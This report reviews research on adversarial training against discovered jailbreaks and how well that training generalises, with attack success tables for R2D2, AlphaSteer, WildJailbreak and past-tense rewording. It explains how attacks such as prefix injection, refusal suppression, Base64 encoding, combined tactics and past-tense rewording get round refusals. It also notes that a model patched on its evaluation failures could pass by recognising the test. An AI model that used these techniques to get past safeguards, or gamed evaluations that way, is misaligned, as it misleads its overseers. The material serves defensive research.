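# Adversarial training against discovered jailbreaks, and what its record says about patching AI failures one at a time

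## What does it mean to train a model against jailbreaks that have been found?

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation that gets a model to comply with such a request. In adversarial training against jailbreaks, a developer takes a jailbreak it has learned of, adds it to the training data with a refusal as the correct response, and trains the model again. Other people then find prompts that work on the updated model, and the developer repeats the process. Users have shared jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media since its first release, and companies have kept updating their models against them, so there is now a long record of what this kind of repair achieves.

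### Refusal training and jailbreaks

A chat model starts as a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. This stage doesn't teach it to refuse requests. Developers then fine-tune it by continuing the training on a much smaller set of examples, many of which teach it to follow instructions. Refusal training is the part of fine-tuning that deals with harmful requests. In its supervised form, developers pair each harmful request with a refusal, and training adjusts the network's weights (its internal numbers) to make that refusal more likely. In its reward form, the model writes its own answers, a person or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

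In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) defined a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden request by submitting a modified version of it. A user might set the request inside a role-play, encode it, or work up to it over several turns of conversation. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) automates the modification by searching for a string of tokens that, when added to a request, makes a model comply. Jailbreaks that work the same way form an attack family.

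Wei and colleagues took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and tried new jailbreaks on models that included GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. Both companies had already updated their models against known jailbreaks, but the new attacks succeeded on all 32 requests. Those models are long out of date, but the result still matters because the companies' safety work had covered the same requests, and only the way they were presented was new.

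### The patching loop

Each round of this training starts with collecting attacks that work. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes recurring exercises in which specialists in cybersecurity, adversarial machine learning and content integrity attacked the models. Meta added their findings to its safety tests and training data. Developers can also draw on public collections of jailbreaks, or have another language model write them.

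Each attack then needs a correct response. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) drew every refusal at random from 20 stock sentences so that the model would not fixate on one wording. *AutoRed* (2025), a system that generates attacks automatically, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write the refusals.

A model that sees only attacks and refusals will start refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, a fault known as over-refusal. Developers therefore mix in ordinary conversations. The dataset in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* has two harmless requests for every harmful one, and *AutoRed* added 7,000 general instructions to 2,000 attacks. Many developers also include borderline prompts, which look dangerous but are safe. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the safety data for K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters, consists of direct harmful requests, jailbreaks, and borderline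 prompts. The right proportions depend on the model. Meta found that its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion-parameter version to reach comparable safety.

The developer then fine-tunes the model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes this kind of supervised training as the safety technique developers use most, both before and after the reward stage. Meta also included attacks and borderline prompts in its preference training, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompt. Finally, the developer retests the model and includes any attacks that still work in the next round.

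Meta's fix for many-shot jailbreaks shows how specific a patch can be. In this attack, the attacker fills a long prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and the model tends to do the same. Meta added training examples of safe behaviour after such demonstrations. It reported that this effectively neutralised the attack even with 256 demonstrations in the prompt, with little or no increase in false refusals.

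### Attack success rate

The usual score in a retest is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark for comparing attacks and defences, write it as

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here the $x_i$ are $N$ attack prompts, $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer to one of them, and $y$ is the harmful behaviour the attacker wants. The function $c$ is a judge, normally another model, which returns 1 if the answer delivers that behaviour and 0 otherwise. If a tester wraps 200 harmful requests in the same role-play and the judge marks 30 answers as harmful, the attack success rate is 15%. If the developer retrains the model and the count falls to 4, the rate is 2%.

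That 2% should be reported with the number of attempts the attacker had. A prompt that draws a harmful answer 5% of the time has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent tries. The gap between one attempt and many is large in practice. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) sampled 64 answers from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 5,000 prompts in WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks. Nearly half of the prompts (2,393) produced a harmful answer at least once. The attack success rate against the same model was 11.5% on a separate test set from the same collection, with one answer per prompt and no random sampling.

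The success rate also depends on how answers are judged. Mazeika and colleagues found that, when answers were scored by the older method of matching set phrases, their length alone could change the rate by up to 30%. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that their ranking changed with the measure of success. Rates from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, and a drop within one paper, under one judge, is better evidence than a low rate by itself.

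Gupta and colleagues then trained the model against the jailbreaks they had found. They kept the prompts that worked only some of the time and used one of the model's own safe answers to each prompt as its training target. They fine-tuned the model on the half of these prompts that had most often produced harmful answers. In a second version, they alternated the same attacks one for one with harmless prompts written in the style of jailbreaks.

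| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Attack success rate (WildJailbreak) | Refusal of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks | Refusal of ordinary harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Trained on attacks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Trained on attacks and harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |

Training only on attacks gave the lowest attack success rate, but the resulting model had mostly learned to refuse anything in the style of a jailbreak, and it also refused about a third of ordinary harmless prompts. A control model, which had the same amount of training on ordinary prompts, refused 32.4% of harmless prompts that looked like jailbreaks, so the attack data caused most of the increase in those refusals. Adding the harmless look-alikes to the training data restored much of the lost usefulness and raised attack success by three percentage points,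 but the model still refused about half of the look-alikes. Without a refusal rate, readers can't tell whether a model with a low attack success rate has become useless. The Llama 3 team similarly described a model that always refuses as "maximally safe, but not helpful in the slightest".

### Adversarial training as a formula

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs chosen to make it fail, with the correct response as the target. Researchers on image recognition gave the idea a precise form before chat models existed. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as

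$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $x$ for an image and $y$ for its correct label. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. $S$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example altering each pixel by up to a fixed small amount. The inner maximum searches for the allowed change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on those worst cases. Training alternates between the two, attacking the current model, updating it on the result, and then attacking the updated model. If the loss ends up small for every change in $S$, no attack inside $S$ can succeed, but the formula gives no guarantee about changes outside $S$.

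For jailbreaks, $x$ becomes a harmful request, $y$ a refusal, and $\delta$ a way of presenting the request. The analogy with images is imperfect because a researcher can state exactly which pixel changes count, but nobody can list every way to reword, encode or lead up to a request. Developers therefore have to train with some substitute for the inner search.

The substitute for searching during training that takes the least computation is a fixed list of old attacks. These come from an earlier search, often against a different model, and training minimises the loss on them. The list may contain few attacks that work on the model being trained. Of the 5,000 WildJailbreak prompts that Gupta and colleagues tried on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 2,607 never worked in 64 attempts, so they produced no failures to train on. A fixed list also isn't updated with attacks that work on the new weights as the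 model changes.

The alternative is to optimise new attacks during training against the current version of the model, but this takes a lot of computation. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find one 20-token suffix for one version of the model. *MART* (2023) took a middle course, updating its attacks four times during training by Mazeika and colleagues' count. It started an attacking model and a target model from the same 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, with about 2,400 hand-written prompts as seeds, and improved the two in alternation, so that each round's attacks were adapted to the target's latest training. Mazeika and colleagues' own method, R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense), keeps updating GCG attacks while the model trains. Latent adversarial training searches for attacks in the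 model's latent activations, the vectors of numbers it computes between input and output, instead of in the prompt.

### What happened with image classifiers

Researchers had already debated weak versus strong inner searches for image models. Early adversarial training used fast attacks that take a single step in the direction that raises the loss. Mądry and colleagues found that, when the allowed changes were large, networks trained this way had no resistance to attacks that take many small steps. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed why in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. The training had bent the loss so sharply around each image that a single step now pointed in a poor direction, which weakened the attack without making the model much stronger. One such network misclassified 26.6% of test images when they computed a one-step attack on the network itself, but 36.3% when they computed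 the same attack on a different, undefended network and carried the altered images over.

Using a multi-step search in the training loop worked much better. Mądry and colleagues reached 89% accuracy under their strongest attack on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 46% on the small photographs of CIFAR10. The protection applied to the kind of attack used in training, but accuracy on MNIST fell sharply when the changes were slightly larger. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, found that training against one type of change offers no guarantee against others and sometimes makes a model more vulnerable to them. Their MNIST model trained on three types together kept only about 50% accuracy. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports the same uneven protection for elastic distortions.

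### Four degrees of novelty

A retest can use attacks from families used in training (seen attacks) or from families left out of it (unseen attacks), and there are degrees between the two. The smallest change is to put a new harmful request into a known jailbreak. A larger one is to alter the jailbreak but keep its principle. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, measured the effect of both changes for six kinds of attack. They retrained an input filter, a separate model that screens prompts before the chat model answers them, so their figures do not carry over directly to retraining the chat model. Their best filter was trained on one example of each kind of attack, plus many imitations written by a language model. For attacks that hide the request in a cipher, the altered variants used a different code from the one in training. The filter cut the attack success rate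 by 99.6% on new requests and by 93.6% on altered variants. The attacks therefore kept 0.4% of their original success rate on new requests and 6.4% on altered variants, sixteen times as much.

A new family is a larger step, since the attack works on a different principle. Results on new families vary. *AutoRed* tested its model on prompts similar in style to the training attacks and on prompts from elsewhere. The model improved significantly on the similar ones, and on one outside set the attack success rate fell by 25.2%. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports a much better result for a defence that selects and rescales a few of a model's attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text). After training on plain harmful requests with no jailbreaks, the model rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, against 96.58% after training on three families. The line between a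 variant and a family is partly a matter of choice. Peng and colleagues counted a new cipher as a variant, but a stricter tester could have called it a new family and reported more impressive generalisation.

Finally, an adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs or optimises the attack against it. Most published tests don't include one, because they reuse fixed lists of old jailbreaks or run standard attack programs with limited computation. Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads). The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority of the 12. Defences can also fail without an attacker who studies them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) found that a jailbreak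 detector left unchanged eventually stops working, because the jailbreaks in circulation change.

In this report, a patch stops the failures used in training, while a general fix also stops failures of the same kind that were left out of training. The greater the distance at which a fix still works, the more general it is.

### Why the history serves as a precedent

An alignment evaluation tests whether a model acts as its developers intend, for example whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. If a model fails by deceiving people, its developer can follow the same loop: collect the scenarios in which it did so, pair each with an honest response, mix them with ordinary conversations, fine-tune the model, and run the evaluation again. The score will probably improve. But the developer may only be removing failures one at a time, as it finds them, while others of the same kind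 remain in situations nobody has tested.

In the image work, Tramèr and colleagues compared their result to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its objective in a way its designer never intended. Their networks did well against the training attack because training had weakened the attack itself. A model trained on its failures in an evaluation could similarly pass by learning to recognise the evaluation's scenarios. This would raise its score but make the test less informative.

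## Does training on one jailbreak protect against others?

Training a model on one family of jailbreaks usually makes it harder to attack with other families. The gain is large for attacks that work much like the ones in training and small for the rest. R2D2 is a clear example. Mazeika and colleagues trained it against a single attack, GCG, then tested it against fifteen attacks and plain harmful requests.

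### How R2D2 trains against GCG

GCG's token search needs a target string, typically the opening words of a compliant answer, and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to produce it. If $f_\theta(t\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the target $t$ after the prompt $x$, GCG minimises

$$L_{\text{GCG}} = -\log f_\theta(t\mid x)$$

Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, to find one attack on a seven-billion-parameter model from scratch. R2D2 updates the model 500 times and uses eight attacks each time, so finding all 4,000 attacks this way would take about 1,300 hours on one chip.

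R2D2 avoids starting from scratch. It keeps a pool of 180 test cases, each consisting of a prompt and its target string, and improves them a little at a time while the model trains. The idea comes from earlier work on cheaper adversarial training for image models. One update goes as follows:

1. R2D2 draws eight test cases at random from the pool.
2. It runs five GCG steps on each of them against the current model and keeps the improved prompts.
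3. It computes two losses on these prompts and a third on ordinary conversations, and adjusts the weights to reduce the sum of the three.
4. After every 50 updates, it resets 20% of the pool (36 test cases), and the search on those cases begins again.

A full GCG search takes 500 steps, so five steps make a weak attack. But R2D2 returns to each test case about 22 times during training, so a case that is never reset goes through roughly 110 steps. R2D2 resets some cases to keep the attacks varied.

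Two of the losses deal with the attacks:

$$L_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - f_\theta(t\mid x)\big) \qquad L_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)$$

The "away" loss penalises the model for giving probability to the attacker's target. The loss is about 2.3 when that probability is 0.9 and about 0.01 when it is 0.01, so an attack that has stopped working has almost no further effect on the weights through this term. The "toward" loss rewards the model for producing a fixed refusal after the same prompt. A model could satisfy both losses by refusing everything, so R2D2 adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss on UltraChat, a collection of harmless conversations, to teach the model to answer normally.

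Mazeika and colleagues trained the base version of Mistral 7B, an open model, for 16 hours on eight A100 GPUs. They built on the code for Zephyr 7B, a chat model fine-tuned from the same base, so Zephyr shows roughly what their model would have been like without R2D2.

### What happened to the other attacks

R2D2 resisted GCG better than any other defence in the comparison that works by changing the model itself. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat and 30.2% for the 13B version. On MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation marked out of ten, the R2D2 model scored 6.0 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 scored 6.5. Mazeika and colleagues regarded this as preserving general performance, but half a point is a visible loss, and the comparison is with a different fine-tune of Mistral 7B. MT-Bench also consists of ordinary questions, so it would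 reveal little over-refusal.

The paper's appendix gives results for each attack on 400 harmful requests. Its GCG figures differ slightly from those in the main text. The last column here is the share of Zephyr's attack success rate that R2D2 removed.

| Attack | How it finds prompts | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Searches for tokens, one request at a time | 69.5% | 5.5% | 92% |
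| GCG, multi-request | Searches for one string that works on many requests | 62.5% | 4.9% | 92% |
| GCG, transfer | Reuses strings found on other models | 61.1% | 0.0% | 100% |
| PEZ | Searches for tokens | 62.5% | 2.9% | 95% |
| GBDA | Searches for tokens | 62.8% | 0.2% | 100% |
| UAT | Searches for tokens | 62.3% | 0.0% | 100% |
| AutoPrompt | Searches for tokens | 60.5% | 5.5% | 91% |
| Zero-shot | A language model writes prompts without feedback | 60.0% | 7.2% | 88% |
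| Human jailbreaks | Fixed prompts written by people | 66.0% | 13.6% | 79% |
| Direct request | No attack | 65.8% | 14.2% | 78% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves variants of hand-written prompts | 75.0% | 17.0% | 77% |
| Stochastic few-shot | A language model imitates earlier promising prompts | 62.0% | 43.5% | 30% |
| PAP | A language model rewrites the request persuasively | 32.9% | 24.3% | 26% |
| TAP, transfer | Reuses TAP prompts found on another model | 69.3% | 54.3% | 22% |
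| PAIR | A language model rewrites the request after each refusal | 58.8% | 48.0% | 18% |
| TAP | As PAIR, but explores several rewrites at once | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9% |

R2D2 weakened every attack, and the more an attack resembled GCG, the more protection R2D2 gave. PEZ, GBDA, UAT and AutoPrompt were not used in training, but like GCG they use the model's gradients to search for tokens, and R2D2 cut their successes by more than 90%. These four are variants of a known attack, whereas PAIR, TAP and few-shot are new families because they use another language model to write fluent text. TAP still succeeded on six in ten requests.

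The large drops in the middle of the table need some care because R2D2 included ordinary refusal training, which alone should help against fixed human prompts and AutoDAN. Zephyr had learned very little refusal, and gave harmful answers to about two-thirds of the requests with no attack. Zephyr's weak refusal also makes the result for PAIR worse than it looks. On Zephyr, PAIR did no better than simply asking, but on the R2D2 model it succeeded more than three times as often as simply asking (48.0% against 14.2%), so rewriting the request undid most of the refusal that the model had learned.

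Llama 2 7B Chat had the opposite weaknesses. GCG worked on it about six times as often as on the R2D2 model, but PAIR and TAP each succeeded on only 9.3% of requests and few-shot on 4.3%. Mazeika and colleagues ranked R2D2 third-best among open models by average attack success rate, behind the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat. A benchmark with fewer token searches would have ranked it lower, because the seven token searches among the sixteen attacks listed succeeded against it 2.7% of the time on average, compared with 31.4% for the other nine.

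The results also bear on the lesson from image classifiers that training can weaken the attack more than it strengthens the model. GCG could not reach a low loss against the R2D2 model, but TAP's success shows that prompts which draw harmful answers still existed and that GCG's search had stopped finding them. R2D2 did make the model safer, since direct requests and human jailbreaks succeeded less often. But a developer who retested only with GCG would have greatly overestimated how safe the model was.

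R2D2's protection also depended on the kind of request. HarmBench has 200 standard requests, which stand alone, and 100 contextual ones, which refer to an accompanying passage of text. With no attack, R2D2 cut harmful answers from 83% to 1% on standard requests, but only from 86% to 48% on contextual ones. GCG itself never succeeded on the standard requests but succeeded on 21% of the contextual ones. The remaining 100 requests ask for copyrighted text, and on these two attacks became slightly more successful after R2D2, with TAP rising from 9% to 12% and PAP from 9.6% to 11.6%. These increases amount to two or three requests, but the uniform improvement therefore holds for the whole set and not for every part of it.

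Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train against several different attacks for protection to generalise. If so, adding each new family of attacks to the training set should make the families still outside it less effective.

### Adding attack families one at a time

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, tested this on a version of Mistral 7B using AlphaSteer, which adjusts the model's latent activations while it answers and leaves its weights unchanged. AlphaSteer learns to move activations caused by a jailbreak towards those that lead to a refusal, and is meant to leave activations from harmless prompts as they are. Chen and colleagues trained it on one attack family, then two, then three, then all six, and tested every version on all six.

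The scores come from StrongREJECT, a judge that rates how specific and harmful an answer is. They run from 0 to 100, and lower is safer. They are averages of harmfulness, so they don't compare directly with the success rates for R2D2. Bold marks the families used in training. The first row comes from the paper's separate test of the undefended model, and the last two columns are recalculated from the individual scores.

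| Families in training | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Few-shot | Mean of unseen families | Mean of PAIR, TAP and few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3 | 74.7 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 65.5 | 40.6 | 59.7 | 56.3 |
| GCG | **8.8** | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 | 32.3 | 32.8 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | **8.1** | **1.9** | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 | 29.2 | 30.8 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | **8.4** | **1.5** | **4.2** | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
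| All six | **8.2** | **1.8** | **3.4** | **7.8** | **7.2** | **6.8** | – | 7.2 |

Each family's score fell sharply once that family entered the training set. AutoDAN fell from 35.8 to 1.9, and GPTFuzz, which makes variants of existing jailbreak templates, fell from 24.4 to 4.2. The mean for unseen families changed little, from 32.3 to 29.2 to 29.6.

That mean is slightly misleading because it covers five families in the GCG row, four in the next and three in the one after. It appears to rise at the end because GPTFuzz leaves the average. PAIR, TAP and few-shot give a fair comparison because they stay unseen until the last row. Their mean fell from 32.8 to 30.8 to 29.6, so training on two extra families reduced it by about three points, or 10%. Training on PAIR, TAP and few-shot themselves then cut it by another 22 points.

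Training on the first family protected against the others much more than training on the second and third did. Training on GCG alone cut the scores of the five unseen families by 37% to 54%. Some of this reduction probably comes from making the model more likely to refuse harmful requests in general, a benefit the developer gets only once. The training protected least against TAP and PAIR. R2D2 also protected less against these two than against few-shot.

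It is hard to predict from the descriptions of two jailbreak families whether training on one will protect against the other. Chen and colleagues group GCG with PAIR and TAP as attacks based on optimisation, and AutoDAN with GPTFuzz and few-shot as attacks based on long templates. But training on GCG helped more against the three template attacks than against PAIR and TAP. Adding AutoDAN to the training then reduced GPTFuzz's score by only 10%, although both are template attacks.

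This is evidence about activation steering on one seven-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning changes far more of a model and could generalise differently. Chen and colleagues also used the experiment to motivate their own competing method, and they give one score per cell with no estimate of variation between runs. Their last step adds PAIR, TAP and few-shot together, so it is unclear from the table whether training on PAIR would protect against its close relative TAP. After training on all six families, the steered model refused 25.6% of harmless borderline prompts, up from 1.7%, while its scores on reasoning, truthfulness and mathematics fell by less than two points.

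### Training on thousands of tactics

Three families may be too few to show the benefit of variety. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, collected thousands of jailbreak tactics from real conversations with chatbots. They read about 200 prompts and named 35 tactics by hand, then had OpenAI's GPT-4 label the tactics in 16,854 harmful prompts from two public chat logs. Merging duplicates left 5,688 distinct tactics. The same procedure found only 162 in 400 prompts written by PAIR, and between 66 and 84 in samples of 500 from each of three public safety-training datasets.

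They used the tactics to build WildJailbreak, the dataset that Gupta and colleagues later tried on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A language model rewrote each plain harmful request with two to seven randomly chosen tactics, and filters removed rewrites that lost the original harmful purpose. The dataset has four parts: plain harmful requests, jailbreaks made from them, plain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and harmless prompts in the style of jailbreaks.

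Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples, with the refusals removed, plus 50,000 examples from each part of WildJailbreak. They also trained versions on only some of the parts. The first three result columns give attack success rates. The DAN column uses a separate collection of jailbreaks that people shared online, named after a well-known role-play prompt.

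| Safety data added | Direct requests (HarmBench) | Held-out WildJailbreak attacks | DAN prompts | Refusal of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain requests, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak-style prompts, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| Jailbreak-style prompts, harmful only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
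| All four parts | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

With all four parts, success on held-out attacks fell from 71.0% to 1.7%, with almost no over-refusal on this test. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 5.84 to 6.29. But the held-out attacks came from the same process as the training data, so they test new requests presented with familiar tactics, the smallest degree of novelty. The same attacks succeeded 14.8% of the time against Llama-3-8B, a newer model, and between 29% and 39% of the time against four versions of GPT-4. The small fine-tuned model did better because it had trained on this kind of prompt, and there is no reason to think it was safer overall.

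The DAN prompts are a harder test because they came from a different source. Their success rate fell from 66.0% to 14.0%, but that is still eight times the rate on the held-out attacks. They are more novel than altered versions of a known attack, but less novel than a new family of attacks. People wrote both the DAN prompts and the chat-log prompts, and many of the same tricks probably appear in both.

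A comparison with older safety data gives better evidence for training on varied tactics. Jiang and colleagues trained another version of the model on a mixture of existing public datasets, including the DAN prompts themselves. DAN attacks still succeeded against it 27.3% of the time, almost twice the rate for the model trained on all of WildJailbreak, and the held-out attacks succeeded 67.7% of the time. In this case, training on a wide range of tactics worked better than training directly on the test family, although the two mixtures also differed in other ways.

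Protection did not carry over even between plain requests and jailbreaks. A model trained on plain requests refused nearly all the plain requests in HarmBench but complied with 57.5% of the held-out jailbreaks. A model trained only on jailbreak-style prompts did well against jailbreaks but answered 20.8% of the plain requests, which should have been easier to refuse.

Besides preventing over-refusal, the harmless jailbreak-style prompts improved protection against DAN prompts. When Jiang and colleagues trained only on harmful jailbreaks, the success rate of held-out attacks fell to 1.0%, the lowest in the table, but DAN prompts succeeded 44.3% of the time, against 16.0% with the harmless prompts included. One likely explanation is that this model, like the one Gupta and colleagues trained only on attacks, had largely learned to refuse a style of prompt, since it also refused more than half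 of the harmless prompts in that style. When harmful and harmless requests appear in the same style, the model has to base its response on the request itself, which carries over better to jailbreaks written in another style. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

None of these tests used strings from a token search such as GCG, so they don't show whether training on thousands of human tactics protects a model against that kind of attack.

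### New requests under the same attacks

In *SoK*, a review of jailbreak attacks and defences with its own experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of changing the requests while keeping the attacks the same. They had found that newer models did much better on HarmBench than older ones, and they suspected that developers might have trained the newer models on HarmBench itself. To find out how much such training could explain, they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on HarmBench. They then ran thirteen attacks on HarmBench's requests and on a new set, filtered to remove requests that resembled HarmBench's in wording or meaning.

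Averaged over both models and all the attacks, the success rate fell by 27.9 percentage points on HarmBench and 26.1 points on the new requests. On these figures, almost all the protection carried over. This fits Peng and colleagues' finding that their input filter lost very little effectiveness when only the harmful request changed.

The paper's averages are less reliable than they look, because its thirteen figures for the fine-tuned Mistral on HarmBench are identical to its thirteen for the fine-tuned Qwen on the new requests. One of the two columns was almost certainly copied by mistake. If the figures belong to Mistral, its average fell by 35 points on HarmBench but only 18 on the new requests, so about half of its protection carried over, and the paper gives no valid result for Qwen on the new requests. The paper also prints two different sets of scores for Qwen on the new requests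 before fine-tuning. The experiment supports the claim that some protection reaches new requests, but not that nearly all of it does.

The results for Qwen on HarmBench aren't affected by the duplication, and they show how unevenly the training worked:

| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B (HarmBench requests) | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer (variants of fixed templates) | 87.5% | 6.0% |
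| PAP (persuasive rewriting) | 75.0% | 42.0% |
| ActorBreaker (gradual, over several turns) | 78.5% | 60.0% |
| PAIR (rewriting after each refusal) | 51.0% | 50.0% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo (automated search for strategies) | 52.0% | 64.0% |

Although the model had trained on the same requests that these attacks carried, PAIR worked as often as before and AutoDAN-Turbo worked more often. As with R2D2, the training stopped attacks that reuse a fixed form but did little against attacks in which another language model keeps rewriting the prompt. Xu and colleagues don't say whether the fine-tuning examples were plain requests or jailbreaks, so we can't tell from the table whether any of these attacks had appeared in training.

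Even after this fine-tuning, the two older models averaged 32.1% on HarmBench, compared with 19.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both of which newer models have since replaced. Xu and colleagues concluded that better data and training explain more of the improvement than exposure to the benchmark does. Their figures suggest that exposure may still matter for some models. Against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, one adaptive attack never succeeded with HarmBench's requests but succeeded 74% of the time with the new ones. ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside another task, went from 0% to 66%. Most other attacks on the model changed far less, and these two jumps need checking because there are errors elsewhere in the data. If they are right, Qwen2.5-Max's protection was tied to particular requests.

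### Known attacks in new combinations

An attacker can step outside the training data by combining known tricks in one prompt. In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) tested this on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters. They combined three well-known jailbreak elements, each of which they describe as having limited effect on modern models, and tried them on 70 prompts, ten in each of seven categories of harm. One element alone had a success rate of 14.3%. All three together reached 71.4%, and one pair did just as well.

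The study is a short preprint from a security company, and its percentages are coarser than they appear. They match a count of categories, one of seven for the single element and five of seven for the full combination. Shida and colleagues report results for only one of the three elements on its own, so the claim that each fails alone is only partly tested. They also can't show which attacks OpenAI had used in training. Still, a rise from one category to five is large for a prompt made entirely of familiar parts.

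Developers can train on combinations of tactics, as Jiang and colleagues did by mixing two to seven in each prompt, but they can't cover them all. The 5,688 tactics in that collection make about 16 million pairs alone, and the model trained on 50,000 harmful jailbreaks.

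## Why does refusal training miss simple rewordings?

In 2024, rewording harmful questions from the present tense to the past was enough to get harmful answers from most leading models, although the same models refused nearly all of the questions in the present tense. The reworded questions got past refusal training without role-play, encoding or strings of odd tokens. They also contain no instruction to drop any rules, and every model can read them easily, so their success is hard to explain with theories of why jailbreaks work.

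### Two proposed causes

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes of jailbreaks and used each to design new attacks. The first cause is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to produce likely text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt that makes these goals conflict. In prefix injection, for example, the attacker tells the model to start its answer with a cheerful opening. The instruction looks harmless, so instruction training favours following it. Refusals almost never follow such an opening in ordinary text, so pretraining favours a full answer. In refusal suppression, the attacker sets style rules that exclude the usual wording of a refusal.

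Wei and colleagues checked that the wording mattered. When they replaced the cheerful opening with a plain greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers that prefix injection had produced. When they reversed the style rules to encourage apologies, they got no harmful answers to any request in their set.

The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining includes far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model has abilities that no refusal example covered. The clearest example is Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 could follow instructions written in Base64, including harmful ones. Wei and colleagues think the models probably learned Base64 in pretraining and that safety training probably included no such requests. They list many similar gaps, such as simple ciphers, words split into pieces, unusual output formats, and a harmful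 request buried among many random ones.

More refusal examples can teach a model to refuse harmful requests written in Base64, but they can't remove the conflict between helping and refusing, because the developer still wants both. Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not resolve this conflict and could widen the gap between what models can do and what safety training covers, since more capable models have more abilities.

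### The past-tense study

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, took 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark with ten categories of harm. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one as a question about how people used to do the thing requested. They tried 20 rewrites of each request and counted the attack as a success if at least one drew a harmful answer. GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a rule-based check judged the answers. The method does not require optimizing the rewrites against the target model.

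The direct-request and future-tense columns below use the GPT-4 judge.

| Model | Direct request | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama-3 judge) | Past tense (rule-based) | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 32% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 61% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 73% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 68% | 59% |
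| Phi-3-Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 70% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 80% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| o1-mini | 3% | 84% | 50% | 77% | 45% |
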